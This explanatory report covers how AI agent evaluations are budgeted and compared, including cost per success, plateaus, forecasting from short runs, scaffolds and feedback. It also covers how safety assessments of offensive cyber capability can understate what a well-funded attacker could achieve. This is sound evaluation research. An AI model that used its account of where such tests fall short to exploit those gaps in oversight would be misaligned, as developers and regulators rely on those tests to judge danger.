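Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If a model succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, someone who keeps trying can expect to spend about $100 per success. The success rate alone makes that ability look negligible. METR describes an equivalent academic measure from 2025, called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success.

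Irregular gives figures for a leading model on two of its cyber challenges.

| Challenge | Turn cap | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 100 | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network attack | 1,000 | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

On the network challenge, the model failed about 23 times for every success, and a failed run cost almost six times as much as a successful one. Of the $965 spent, only about $7 went to the run that succeeded.

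The $965 could also be far from the true cost per success. One success in 24 runs would give a success rate of 4.16%. If that was the whole sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular used cost per success to compare budgets. With a very low cap, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. Raising the cap brings more successes and lowers the cost of each one. Eventually, in most of the runs still going, the agent has made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem it cannot solve, and a higher cap mainly makes those failures more expensive. On difficult tasks from both organizations, the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, so that they learn as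 much as possible about a model without overspending.

An invented example shows how the calculation works. An agent makes ten runs at a task, and tokens cost $1 per million. With no token cap, one run would succeed after 2 million tokens, two after 4 million, one after 5 million, one after 20 million and one after 40 million. The other four would never succeed.

| Cap per run (tokens) | Cost of ten runs | Successes | Cost per success |
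|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | 0 | – |
| 2 million | $20 | 1 | $20.00 |
| 5 million | $45 | 4 | $11.25 |
| 10 million | $75 | 4 | $18.75 |
| 20 million | $135 | 5 | $27.00 |
| 40 million | $235 | 6 | $39.17 |

With a cap of 5 million tokens per run, for example, the four successful runs use 15 million tokens in total and the six failed runs use 30 million, so the ten runs cost $45.

The cost per success is lowest at a cap of 5 million tokens, where the agent solves the task in four runs out of ten, but it can solve the task in six. The minimum shows only where further successes start to cost more than the average so far. Raising the cap from 5 million to 20 million tokens costs another $90 and brings one more success, which raises the average cost but is still evidence of what the agent can do.

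If gains are log-linear, the number of tokens used per success can start rising very early. The hypothetical agent in the first section succeeds 30% of the time at 1 million tokens and gains 4 percentage points with each doubling. Over 100 runs, raising its cap from 1 million to 2 million tokens uses about 68 million more tokens and produces four more successes. That is about 17 million tokens for each, compared with an average of at most 3.3 million for the first 30. Tokens per success are therefore already rising at 1 million tokens, although the agent would succeed half the time at 32 million.

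The cheapest cap is thus a poor guide to the most a model can do, but it is more useful for estimating what a persistent user would pay. In the invented example, someone with unlimited attempts should abandon each run after 5 million tokens and try again. But restarting helps only if the agent can finish the task within the lower cap. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so there is no evidence that repeated runs of 10 million would have worked.

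Evaluators also have to find the cheapest cap separately for each model, because token prices alone do not determine the cost per success. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the models compared but a cost per success of $93.30, against $18.90 and $11.20 for the others. Prices also change over time, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars. It notes that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. If all prices fell by the same proportion, the cheapest cap would stay at the same number of tokens.

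If a model never solves a task, evaluators can't report a cost per success. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2. Even after 100 failed runs at $10 each, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate a success would cost roughly $330.

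### Growth at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues look instead at how fast the score is still rising when the test ends. If $y(t)$ is the score at budget $t$, in percentage points, the growth at the cap is

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

The numerator is the gain over the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by $\log_{10} 2$ (about 0.301) converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. For example, if a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, its growth is 2 ÷ 0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The researchers' threshold for a plateau, 1 point per tenfold increase, corresponds to a gain of about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

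| Benchmark | Token cap | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | 50 million | All ten |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All six |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the later models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2; Opus 4.5 only without feedback; Opus 4.6 only with feedback |
| HLE | 5 million | Opus 4.6; Opus 4 only with feedback |
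| HealthBench | 10 million | None of the six |

On the CTFs and TerminalBench, even the highest budget was too small to show any model's maximum performance. On HealthBench, all six models had leveled off by 16,000 tokens, the typical published budget.

The two plateaus on The Last Ones probably have opposite causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the newest, leveled off at a high score, though short of the maximum.

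The 1-point threshold is a convention, and a few runs can determine whether a model is above or below it. With five runs at each of the 71 CTFs, one success between 25 million and 50 million tokens gives growth of 0.9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and two give 1.9. A model therefore counts as still improving if two of its 355 runs succeed that late. On FrontierMath, which has twelve tasks, one late success in 60 runs gives 5.5 points. The mixed results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro may likewise come from one or two late successes rather than an effect of feedback.

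The convention also treats every percentage point as equally important. METR points out that eliminating a model's last few failures can matter far more than an equal improvement in the middle of the scale. A curve that rises from 99% to 99.9% with ten times the tokens counts as flat, although the model now fails only a tenth as often. A rise from 0% to 0.9% also counts as flat, but it would matter to Irregular, because evaluators could then estimate the cost of solving a task that the model had never solved before.

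### Misleading plateaus

A flat curve can also result from how the evaluator ran the test. Suppose an agent may use 50 million tokens but only 250 turns, and each run reaches its last turn after about 16 million tokens. The curve will be flat from there onward because every run has already ended. A time limit can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by repeating any run in which a single model call hit their 90-minute limit.

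However, the researchers' rule for ending repetitive runs stopped almost all the HealthBench runs early, so growth just below the 10-million-token cap was bound to be small. They also warn that the rule may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

The HealthBench plateau applies only to single long runs. The researchers also divided the same total budget among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any of them gave a good enough answer. The average success rate rose from 50% to 78%. More compute could therefore still help on HealthBench if someone can pick out the best answer.

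A cap can also create a misleading rise if agents hurry to submit answers just below it, as METR suspected in its tests with Claude Code. An agent that knows its budget may plan differently from the start. METR compares this to how a person would work differently if they expected to spend a week on a problem rather than a day.

Evaluators usually derive the lower part of a capability curve from the same long runs as the upper part, so the lower part may be less reliable. If an agent with a 50-million-token budget uses its first 5 million tokens on careful exploration, its score at that point may be lower than if it had known its budget was only 5 million. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

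### Minimum informative budgets

In July 2026, AISI said it was working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach had stopped rising with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Reach rises only when the model solves additional tasks, whereas its overall score can also rise because it succeeds more often on tasks already within its reach. AISI also reports reach and reliability at each budget to help distinguish a weak model from one that had too few tokens.

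AISI presented this as work in progress and didn't recommend any budgets. Reach is also a limited guide because it stops rising once a model can solve every task in the test, even if the model could do more on harder ones. It can also miss rare successes. A model that solves a task one time in ten has only about an 8% chance of succeeding in at least two of five runs, so the task would usually count as out of reach.

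Evaluators can also consider how long the tasks take humans, which AISI calls a useful predictor of the compute an agent needs to succeed at cyber and software tasks. Under the power law in the previous section, a 20-hour task needs at least 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Evaluators can use this to recognize a budget that is clearly too small, but not to confirm that one is large enough.

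For some purposes, an evaluator does not need to find a plateau. METR's expenditure horizon is the highest level of spending at which an agent does at least as well as a human would for the same money. If an agent does better than a human for $100 but worse for $5,000, its horizon lies between those amounts, and a customer with $5,000 to spend would do better to hire the human. The horizon has no finite value if the agent does better at every level of spending, and it is unstable if the agent's and the human's performance rise at similar rates as spending increases. It is also less useful for safety tests, because an attacker may have no human expert to hire.

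AISI has since released optstop, a tool for reducing the number of runs, which is the other large part of the cost. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes how the tool tracks the range in which a model's true performance probably lies. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test continues to its planned end. In AISI's trials, which covered three kinds of scoring and three levels of model performance, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores.

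Those trials used public benchmarks such as MATH, GPQA Diamond and WritingBench, which consist of questions and writing tasks rather than long agent runs. AISI notes that the savings may be smaller if the evaluator planned few runs, as is common in agent tests, but that cutting even a few long runs can save a lot.

An evaluator could use the savings for longer runs, but optstop does not show how long those runs need to be. If every run stops at 2 million tokens, optstop can produce a very precise estimate of a score that is too low. The tool can also stop too soon when successes are rare, so AISI designed it to require more data if the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

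### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Evaluators could avoid much of the cost if they could predict a model's score at a high budget from shorter runs. Brown argues in his Stanford slides that safety evaluations should estimate how a model would perform with more test-time compute than the evaluator used. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he also proposes updating developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. AISI says it is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance, but lists whether this can be done as an open question.

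The simplest forecast extends a log-linear curve in a straight line. The hypothetical agent that scores 30% at 1 million tokens and 34% at 2 million would reach about 53% at 50 million. But a small error in the slope changes a forecast that far out by a lot. If the true gain per doubling were 3 or 5 points instead of 4, the agent would reach 47% or 58%.

The curve may also have a different shape. METR lists power laws as another common pattern, in which each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. A power law through the same two scores gives 61% at 50 million tokens and an impossible score above 100% before 1 billion. METR adds that there may be no consistent relationship.

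*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines the individual tasks behind the smooth average. It finds that an agent's successes at any one task tend to occur within a narrow range of token counts on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success therefore stays low at first, climbs steeply and then levels off as the budget grows. Many such S-shaped curves, each climbing at a different budget, can add up to a nearly straight line.

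Short runs can still distinguish successive generations of models. The researchers did this by fitting a statistical model to 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. Twenty such runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, could use almost 27 billion.

However, predicting what a newer generation of models will be able to do is harder than telling it apart from an older one. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models solve new tasks, and that it is hard to predict which ones from limited data and older models. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep lengthening their runs, and can use statistical methods to learn more from each result.

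Tasks that agents solve only late in a run are especially hard to forecast. If an agent fails all five runs at 10 million tokens, the evaluator can't tell from those failures whether it would have succeeded at 20 million or never. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's March study needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens. In a safety test, such tasks could include the most dangerous ones.

The Last Ones shows that a forecast can be too low or too high. No model completed a run at 10 million tokens, so an evaluator extrapolating from that result would have predicted no completions at 100 million, where Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs. A forecast based on the number of steps completed could have been too high, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made early gains on that measure and then leveled off.

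*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested forecasts mainly on language model training, but also on agents doing research tasks. Given the start of a single agent's run, no forecaster did better than assuming the agent's score would stay the same. Agents improved in sudden steps with long flat stretches between them, so a flat stretch did not mean the agent had finished improving.

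Combining several runs on each task worked better. The forecasts could then rank the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Such a ranking could help an evaluator decide which tasks to give a larger budget, but it would not give the score at that budget.

The results for training runs also suggest that smooth curves are easier to forecast than noisy ones. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on noisier reward curves. No method reliably predicted which training runs would fail. If agent runs are similar, evaluators will struggle to save money by cutting short the runs that will fail.

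Some behavior may appear only after an agent has been working for a long time. Brown says that the only way to be sure what a model that operates for months will do after one month is to run it for a month. Spending more money to run a thousand copies for an hour each would not shorten the wait, because none of them would have a month of its own earlier work, notes and mistakes to build on.

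## What makes a comparison between two models fair?

A comparison between two models is fair if differences in the test conditions cannot explain the difference in their scores. Giving both models the same budget removes one such difference, but evaluators also have to decide how to measure the budget, how many answers each model may submit and which scaffold to use. The right choices depend on what the comparison is for.

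### Maximum settings or equal budgets?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) compared the new model with GPT-5.4 by listing one score per model on each benchmark. The gains varied across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 58.6% | 0.9 |
| CyberGym (cyber tasks) | 79.0% | 81.8% | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 51.7% | 4.1 |
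| TerminalBench | 75.1% | 82.7% | 7.6 |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | 27.1% | 35.4% | 8.3 |

In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown recalled that people who saw these figures doubted GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 until they had used it for a few hours. He attributed their doubt to the figures' format, which did not control for compute. At its maximum setting, GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer than GPT-5.5. With equal thinking time, he said, GPT-5.5 is far ahead.

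Suppose two models each gain 4 points whenever their token budget doubles, and the newer one needs a quarter as many tokens to reach any given score. At their maximum settings, the older model uses 4 million tokens and the newer one uses 1 million, and they get the same score. If both stop at 1 million tokens, the newer model leads by 8 points.

Comparing two models at their maximum settings shows the best performance customers can select, while giving both the same compute shows which uses it better. Neither comparison shows the most each model can do, because a scaffold can keep a model working long after a single response would have ended. People often suggest to Brown that both models should run until their scores stop rising, but he said recent models can take weeks to reach that point on some benchmarks.

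Brown works for OpenAI, so his account is not independent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on three coding benchmarks while using fewer tokens, which fits his explanation. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That 19-point gap is much larger than the one on CyberGym, but either the difficulty of the tasks or the budget could explain that. Easy tests can hide differences between models. Every current frontier model had fully solved AISI's basic tasks by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

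Evaluators can also fix the score and compare how much inference-time compute each model needs to reach it. In the invented example, the newer model always needs a quarter of the tokens, so one ratio describes the whole difference. METR (2026) cautions that real models often don't differ by a constant ratio, because a new model may reach scores that were almost impossible for its predecessor at any budget. The comparison then has no finite figure for the older model.

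A buyer who can put a price on performance can let each model use the budget that suits it best. METR's expenditure-adjusted score $\hat{s}$ is defined by

$$U(\hat{s}, 0) = \max_{x \ge 0} U(s(x), x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score after spending $x$, and $U$ is the value of that result to the buyer after paying for it. The adjusted score is the score that would be equally valuable if it were free. For example, suppose that each percentage point is worth $2 to a buyer, and that a model can score 60% for $10 or 70% for $50. The cheaper option is worth as much as a free score of 55%, and the dearer one as much as a free 45%, so the adjusted score is 55%. A buyer who values each point at $20 would choose the dearer option, and might also prefer a different model.

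### Tokens, dollars or time?

GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.4 depends on whether the evaluator measures the budget in tokens, time or money. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that OpenAI charges roughly twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 and that, according to OpenAI, the two models produce tokens at the same speed. If GPT-5.5 solves a task with half as many tokens, it takes half as long but costs about the same, so it would look better in a comparison at equal tokens than in one at equal cost.

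Token counts do not change when a provider changes its prices, which makes them useful for tracking progress over several years. But developers divide text into tokens differently. If a file takes up 100,000 tokens for one model and 130,000 for another, the second model can read about 23% less text on the same token budget. A large model also does more computation per token than a small one. Companies also name their reasoning settings differently. To run every model at high effort, McFadyen and colleagues chose "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's.

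Comparing models by dollar cost shows what a customer would pay, but the same tokens can have several prices. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 at half the standard rate through its Batch and Flex services and at 2.5 times the standard rate with priority processing. Under a $10 cap, a model can therefore use five times as many tokens at the lowest rate as at the highest. Several companies may also host the same open-weight model and charge different prices for it. A comparison in dollars is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the provider, the rate and the date.

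Token prices can also leave out much of the cost. METR recommends counting everything the agent spends, including the cost of running experiments. Otherwise, an agent that generates few tokens but runs a graphics processor all day would look cheap.

Elapsed time matters to someone with a deadline, but it depends heavily on the service running the model. In Codex, GPT-5.5 has a fast mode that produces tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the cost. With a one-hour limit, the same model could produce 50% more tokens if the evaluator paid for fast mode.

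Time limits especially favor parallel work. Ten runs in parallel take about as long as one but use up to ten times the compute. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but reasons in parallel, and OpenAI charges six times as much per token for it. Pro scored 90.1% on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. A reader who saw only the scores might think Pro was a more capable model.

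Brown made the same point about scaffolds. A developer can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best response and report a higher score, even though the system may be no better than its rivals at equal compute. He would also hold services that route a question among several models to the same budget.

The evaluator also has to decide how to spread the budget over the tasks. A $5 cap that is generous for a ten-minute task is tight for a week-long one. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* suggests plotting performance against the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task, which gives long tasks proportionally larger budgets. METR adds that capping each task is different from setting an average for the whole test. With an average, a model that can identify the hard tasks can spend less on the easy ones and more where it helps.

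### Should the model know its budget?

METR says that agents and humans should ideally know both their budget and how the evaluator will score their work. Knowing the budget helps an agent plan, and knowing the scoring rule helps it decide whether to submit a guess. Guessing makes sense if wrong answers are not penalized, but not if only the last answer counts.

A fair comparison requires giving both models the same information. If each model uses its own scaffold, their information may differ because only one scaffold may display the remaining tokens. In the study that compared attack and defense, no agent was told how much money it had left, so the models were on equal terms, but none could plan its spending.

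A capability curve takes more tokens to measure when the model is told its budget, because a long run is then a poor guide to how the model would perform with a smaller budget, and each budget needs its own runs. Testing budgets of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 million tokens separately could take 91 million tokens per attempt, instead of 50 million for a single long run.

### How many answers may a model submit?

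Two evaluators can give the same model the same token cap and still get very different scores. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much agents gained when they could submit again after their first answer, with and without oracle feedback.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
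| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

On HLE, the six models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time. Further submissions raised the success rate to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. A developer could therefore roughly double a model's apparent score by allowing more submissions and giving feedback. The researchers found clear evidence of a benefit from feedback only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. The differences on the other benchmarks could be due to chance.

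Whether agents can submit more than once can affect scores more than the token budget does. On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points, while letting agents submit again added about 14 points, most of it within three submissions. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first is based on HealthBench's graded scores and the second on those scores converted to success or failure.

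Published scores are easy to misread. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's announcement, while the six older models in McFadyen and colleagues' study averaged about 67%. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5.5 is worse, because the study used 100 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and gave agents many chances to submit. The older models averaged about 53% on their first submissions.

### When is oracle feedback realistic?

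Oracle feedback is realistic if the user can check the answer. In a CTF, the agent can confirm that it has succeeded by finding the flag. A computer can also check a formal proof, and a programmer can often run a program to see whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Someone who asks a question like those in HLE, the benchmark where feedback helped most, usually doesn't know the answer and so cannot tell the model to keep trying until it is right.

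SWE-Bench Pro is a less clear case. A developer can run a project's existing tests, but the feedback in the study came from the tests that determined the score. A developer who has just found a bug may not have a test that shows whether it is fixed.

Feedback can also reward guessing. If a question has five possible answers, a model that receives feedback after each guess will find the right one by its fifth attempt through elimination alone. The researchers removed HLE's multiple-choice questions for this reason.

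Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to benefit from a grader's mistakes. A small language model graded the HLE answers, so the researchers checked a sample with two stronger models. Where the stronger models agreed, the original grader had wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect submissions, far too few to explain the gains. It had wrongly rejected 22 of 184 correct ones.

Even without feedback, a score can overstate a model's performance if it gives credit when any submission is correct, because a user would have to recognize the correct one. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could often choose among submissions well enough to recover much of the difference in score on some benchmarks. A fairer score for those benchmarks would include the selector's cost and mistakes.

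### One long run or ten shorter ones?

The number of runs can also change the result when the total budget stays the same, as it did on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues split the budget equally among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The table shows how this affected the results on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs start to do better |
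|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| HLE | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget between separate attempts helped most on HealthBench and HLE, where an agent had no tools and could answer quickly. On FrontierMath, the gain was a third of one task, and ten separate attempts did better than one long attempt only once agents had most of the tested budget.

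On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget into many short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Splitting therefore tends to narrow the gap between old and new models. If it raises an older model's score from 50% to 62% and a newer one's from 70% to 73%, the newer model's lead falls from 20 points to 11. The evidence for this trend comes from only six models, and the newer ones often had less room to improve.

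Counting any successful run also assumes that someone can tell which run succeeded. Li, Ming and colleagues tested this assumption on General AgentBench. Going from one run to four raised the chance that at least one was correct by about half, but the models often failed to identify the correct run. The researchers had them choose by judging each run separately, by comparing runs in pairs or by taking the most common answer. None of these methods matched the score that counted any success, and some did worse as the number of runs grew. GPT-5 usually judged the runs no better than the models that produced them.

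This is why pass@k is a fair measure for CTFs but can overstate what users would get from a model on other tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* likewise describes repeated sampling as practical in domains where solutions are easy to check.

### Should every model use the same scaffold?

A shared scaffold gives every model the same tools and instructions, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. But the same scaffold can suit some models better than others. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was 62.7% with ARC Prize's shared scaffold and 99.9% with the tailored one. A hypothetical rival that scored 80% with both would be well ahead of Astra when both used the shared scaffold and well behind when both used the tailored one.

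The choice of tools can have a similar effect. Li, Ming and colleagues tested ten models with only the tools designed for each kind of task, and also with a single large collection covering every kind of task, from which the models had to choose. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.5 points with the specialized tools, 60.9% to 48.4%, but by only 2.1 points with the full collection, 47.1% to 45.0%. Both comparisons gave the two models the same tools, but the first is more relevant to a company building an agent for one job, and the second to someone choosing a general assistant.

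A score from a tailored scaffold better reflects what a model can do in a finished product, but it also depends partly on how much work went into the scaffold. A developer could exaggerate its lead by tuning the scaffold for its own model and testing a rival's model with default settings. But tailoring does not always help. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over METR's own scaffolds, so the large effect of tailoring on ARC-AGI-3 may not be typical.

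Comparisons with humans raise the same problem. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. Astra built tools such as maze solvers and combat simulators for individual games. ARC Prize's human players could not run code, so ARC Prize treats these results as measuring the model and its tools together rather than as a direct comparison with humans.

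A shared scaffold is better for tracking progress across many models, provided readers treat the scores as lower bounds. For deciding which product to use, or how capable a particular model is, it is more informative to make a serious attempt to find a good scaffold for each model. Evaluators can publish both kinds of result, as ARC Prize now does, but then they have to test each model twice.

### What do developers and leaderboards report?

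Some leaderboards now show the cost of each score. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task for every model on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. It also began reporting cached input tokens and their effect on cost. ARC Prize lists a cost next to each score.

These figures help readers judge whether a higher score came from a better model or from more spending. But an average cost per task does not show how the model would perform with a smaller or larger budget. It can also hide large differences in cost between tasks. A model that costs $1 on each of ten tasks has the same average as one that costs 10 cents on nine of them and $9.10 on the last.

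Many sources give readers much less to go on. The 61 that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed often left out more than the token limit.

| Detail | Sources that did not state it |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | 57 |
| Spending limit | 57 |
| Time limit | 47 |
| Token limit | 42 |
| Number of runs per task | 34 |
| Number of submissions per run | 28 |

An evaluator who caps tokens may have no reason to cap turns or spending as well, so not every missing limit is a sign of poor reporting. But every agent test has some number of runs and submissions, and more than half of the sources did not say how many runs they used for each task.

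McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide shared range. They also ask evaluators to state and justify how many submissions they allow, what feedback they give and how they divide compute among runs. AISI warns that comparisons based on restricted budgets can be unequal, and now tests models at several budgets.

Brown considers it acceptable either to hold every model to a stated budget in tokens, money or time, or to plot performance against compute, as he also proposed in his ICML talk. A plot is more informative if the curves cross. If, for example, one model leads at budgets below 5 million tokens and another leads above that, an evaluator who tested only one budget could declare either the winner, depending on the budget.

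The format has been slow to change. The table of single scores that Brown criticized came from his own company, and he said on No Priors that he was frustrated by researchers who recognize the problem but keep reporting results the old way.

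## Which budgets should a safety assessment cover?

A safety assessment should cover the budgets that people who might misuse the model could realistically spend. Evaluators can test thoroughly at the low end of that range, where a run costs a few dollars. At the high end, where a government might spend millions, they can afford to test the model on only a few tasks and have to estimate its performance on the rest. OpenAI's safety framework gives evaluators little guidance on where to stop.

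### Thresholds and capability curves

A developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a curve of capability against token budget often has no obvious point at which the answer changes from no to yes. AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, could fall below a threshold when tested with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

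Even the 5% is hard to interpret if an attacker can try again. If each 2-million-token run at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, 25 runs use 50 million tokens in total and succeed at least once about 72% of the time, which is better than one long run. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, trying again adds nothing.

The choice of budget matters most when a developer wants to conclude that a model is below a threshold. If a model does something dangerous in a $10 run, the evaluator doesn't need a larger budget to know that it can. If the model fails with $10, the evaluator has learned little about what it could do with $1,000.

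A threshold's wording may not specify which budget an assessment should cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Neither definition limits cost or time, so, read literally, a model that can do this would reach Critical whether each attack took $50 or $5 million in tokens.

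In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. It used automated benchmarks and expert assessments, in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI reported that Astra needed far fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the benchmarks, but it did not tie its conclusion to any level of spending. That omission matters little for a positive finding, but it would have mattered much more if OpenAI had concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

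### From a few dollars to $10 million

In his Forethought essay on inference scaling, Toby Ord points out that a dollar a day once bought everyone the same quality of AI assistance. With reasoning models, people who pay more can get better answers. A low-budget test therefore shows what very many people could do with a model, while a high-budget test shows what a few well-funded groups could do.

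In his Stanford slides, Brown says that safety evaluations typically have budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. The second figure is 100,000 times the first, or almost 17 doublings. An agent that gained 4 percentage points with each doubling would gain about 66 points over that range.

No published cyber test comes close to covering the whole range of budgets. AISI's capability curves stop at 50 million or 100 million tokens, and a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus cost about $85. Some newer tests cost more than Brown's $100. GPT-6 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy cost $429, and one MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600, but $10 million is almost 4,000 times the cost of that attempt.

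Running a whole test suite at the largest budget in the range is not feasible. The table shows the maximum cost of running one model on a suite of 71 tasks, the number of CTFs in McFadyen and colleagues' set. The actual cost would be lower if some runs succeeded early.

| Budget per run | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $710 | $3,550 |
| $100 | $7,100 | $35,500 |
| $10,000 | $710,000 | $3.55 million |
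| $1 million | $71 million | $355 million |
| $10 million | $710 million | $3.55 billion |

Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Five runs per task at $10 million each would cost more than three times that minimum.

A single agent could not spend $10 million in a reasonable time either. The Astra models cost about $10 or $11 per hour on Zero Energy. At that rate, $10 million would pay for nearly a million hours, or more than a century of work by one agent. A government would have to divide the money among many agents, and a thousand agents would spend it in about 40 days. A realistic test at this budget would therefore have to measure how well large groups of agents work in parallel, which can't be learned from one long run.

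Brown proposes projecting performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, but such forecasts are unreliable for tasks that agents solve only late in a run. Evaluators can also save expensive runs for a few important tasks. OpenAI's framework already has two kinds of test that could be used this way. Every covered model gets automated "scalable evaluations", and the company's Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", which may include expensive outside studies. Ten runs with a budget of $10,000 each would cost at most $100,000, which is affordable for a large developer if it has chosen the tasks well.

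### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

In February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it describes as a specialized reasoning mode (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The company reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but published no safety results with the release. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed.

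Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. He argued that scrutinizing companies that disclose risks, but not those that disclose nothing, would create a bad incentive. After making a statement that it had to correct, Google said that the upgrade did not technically trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run additional tests and would soon share the results.

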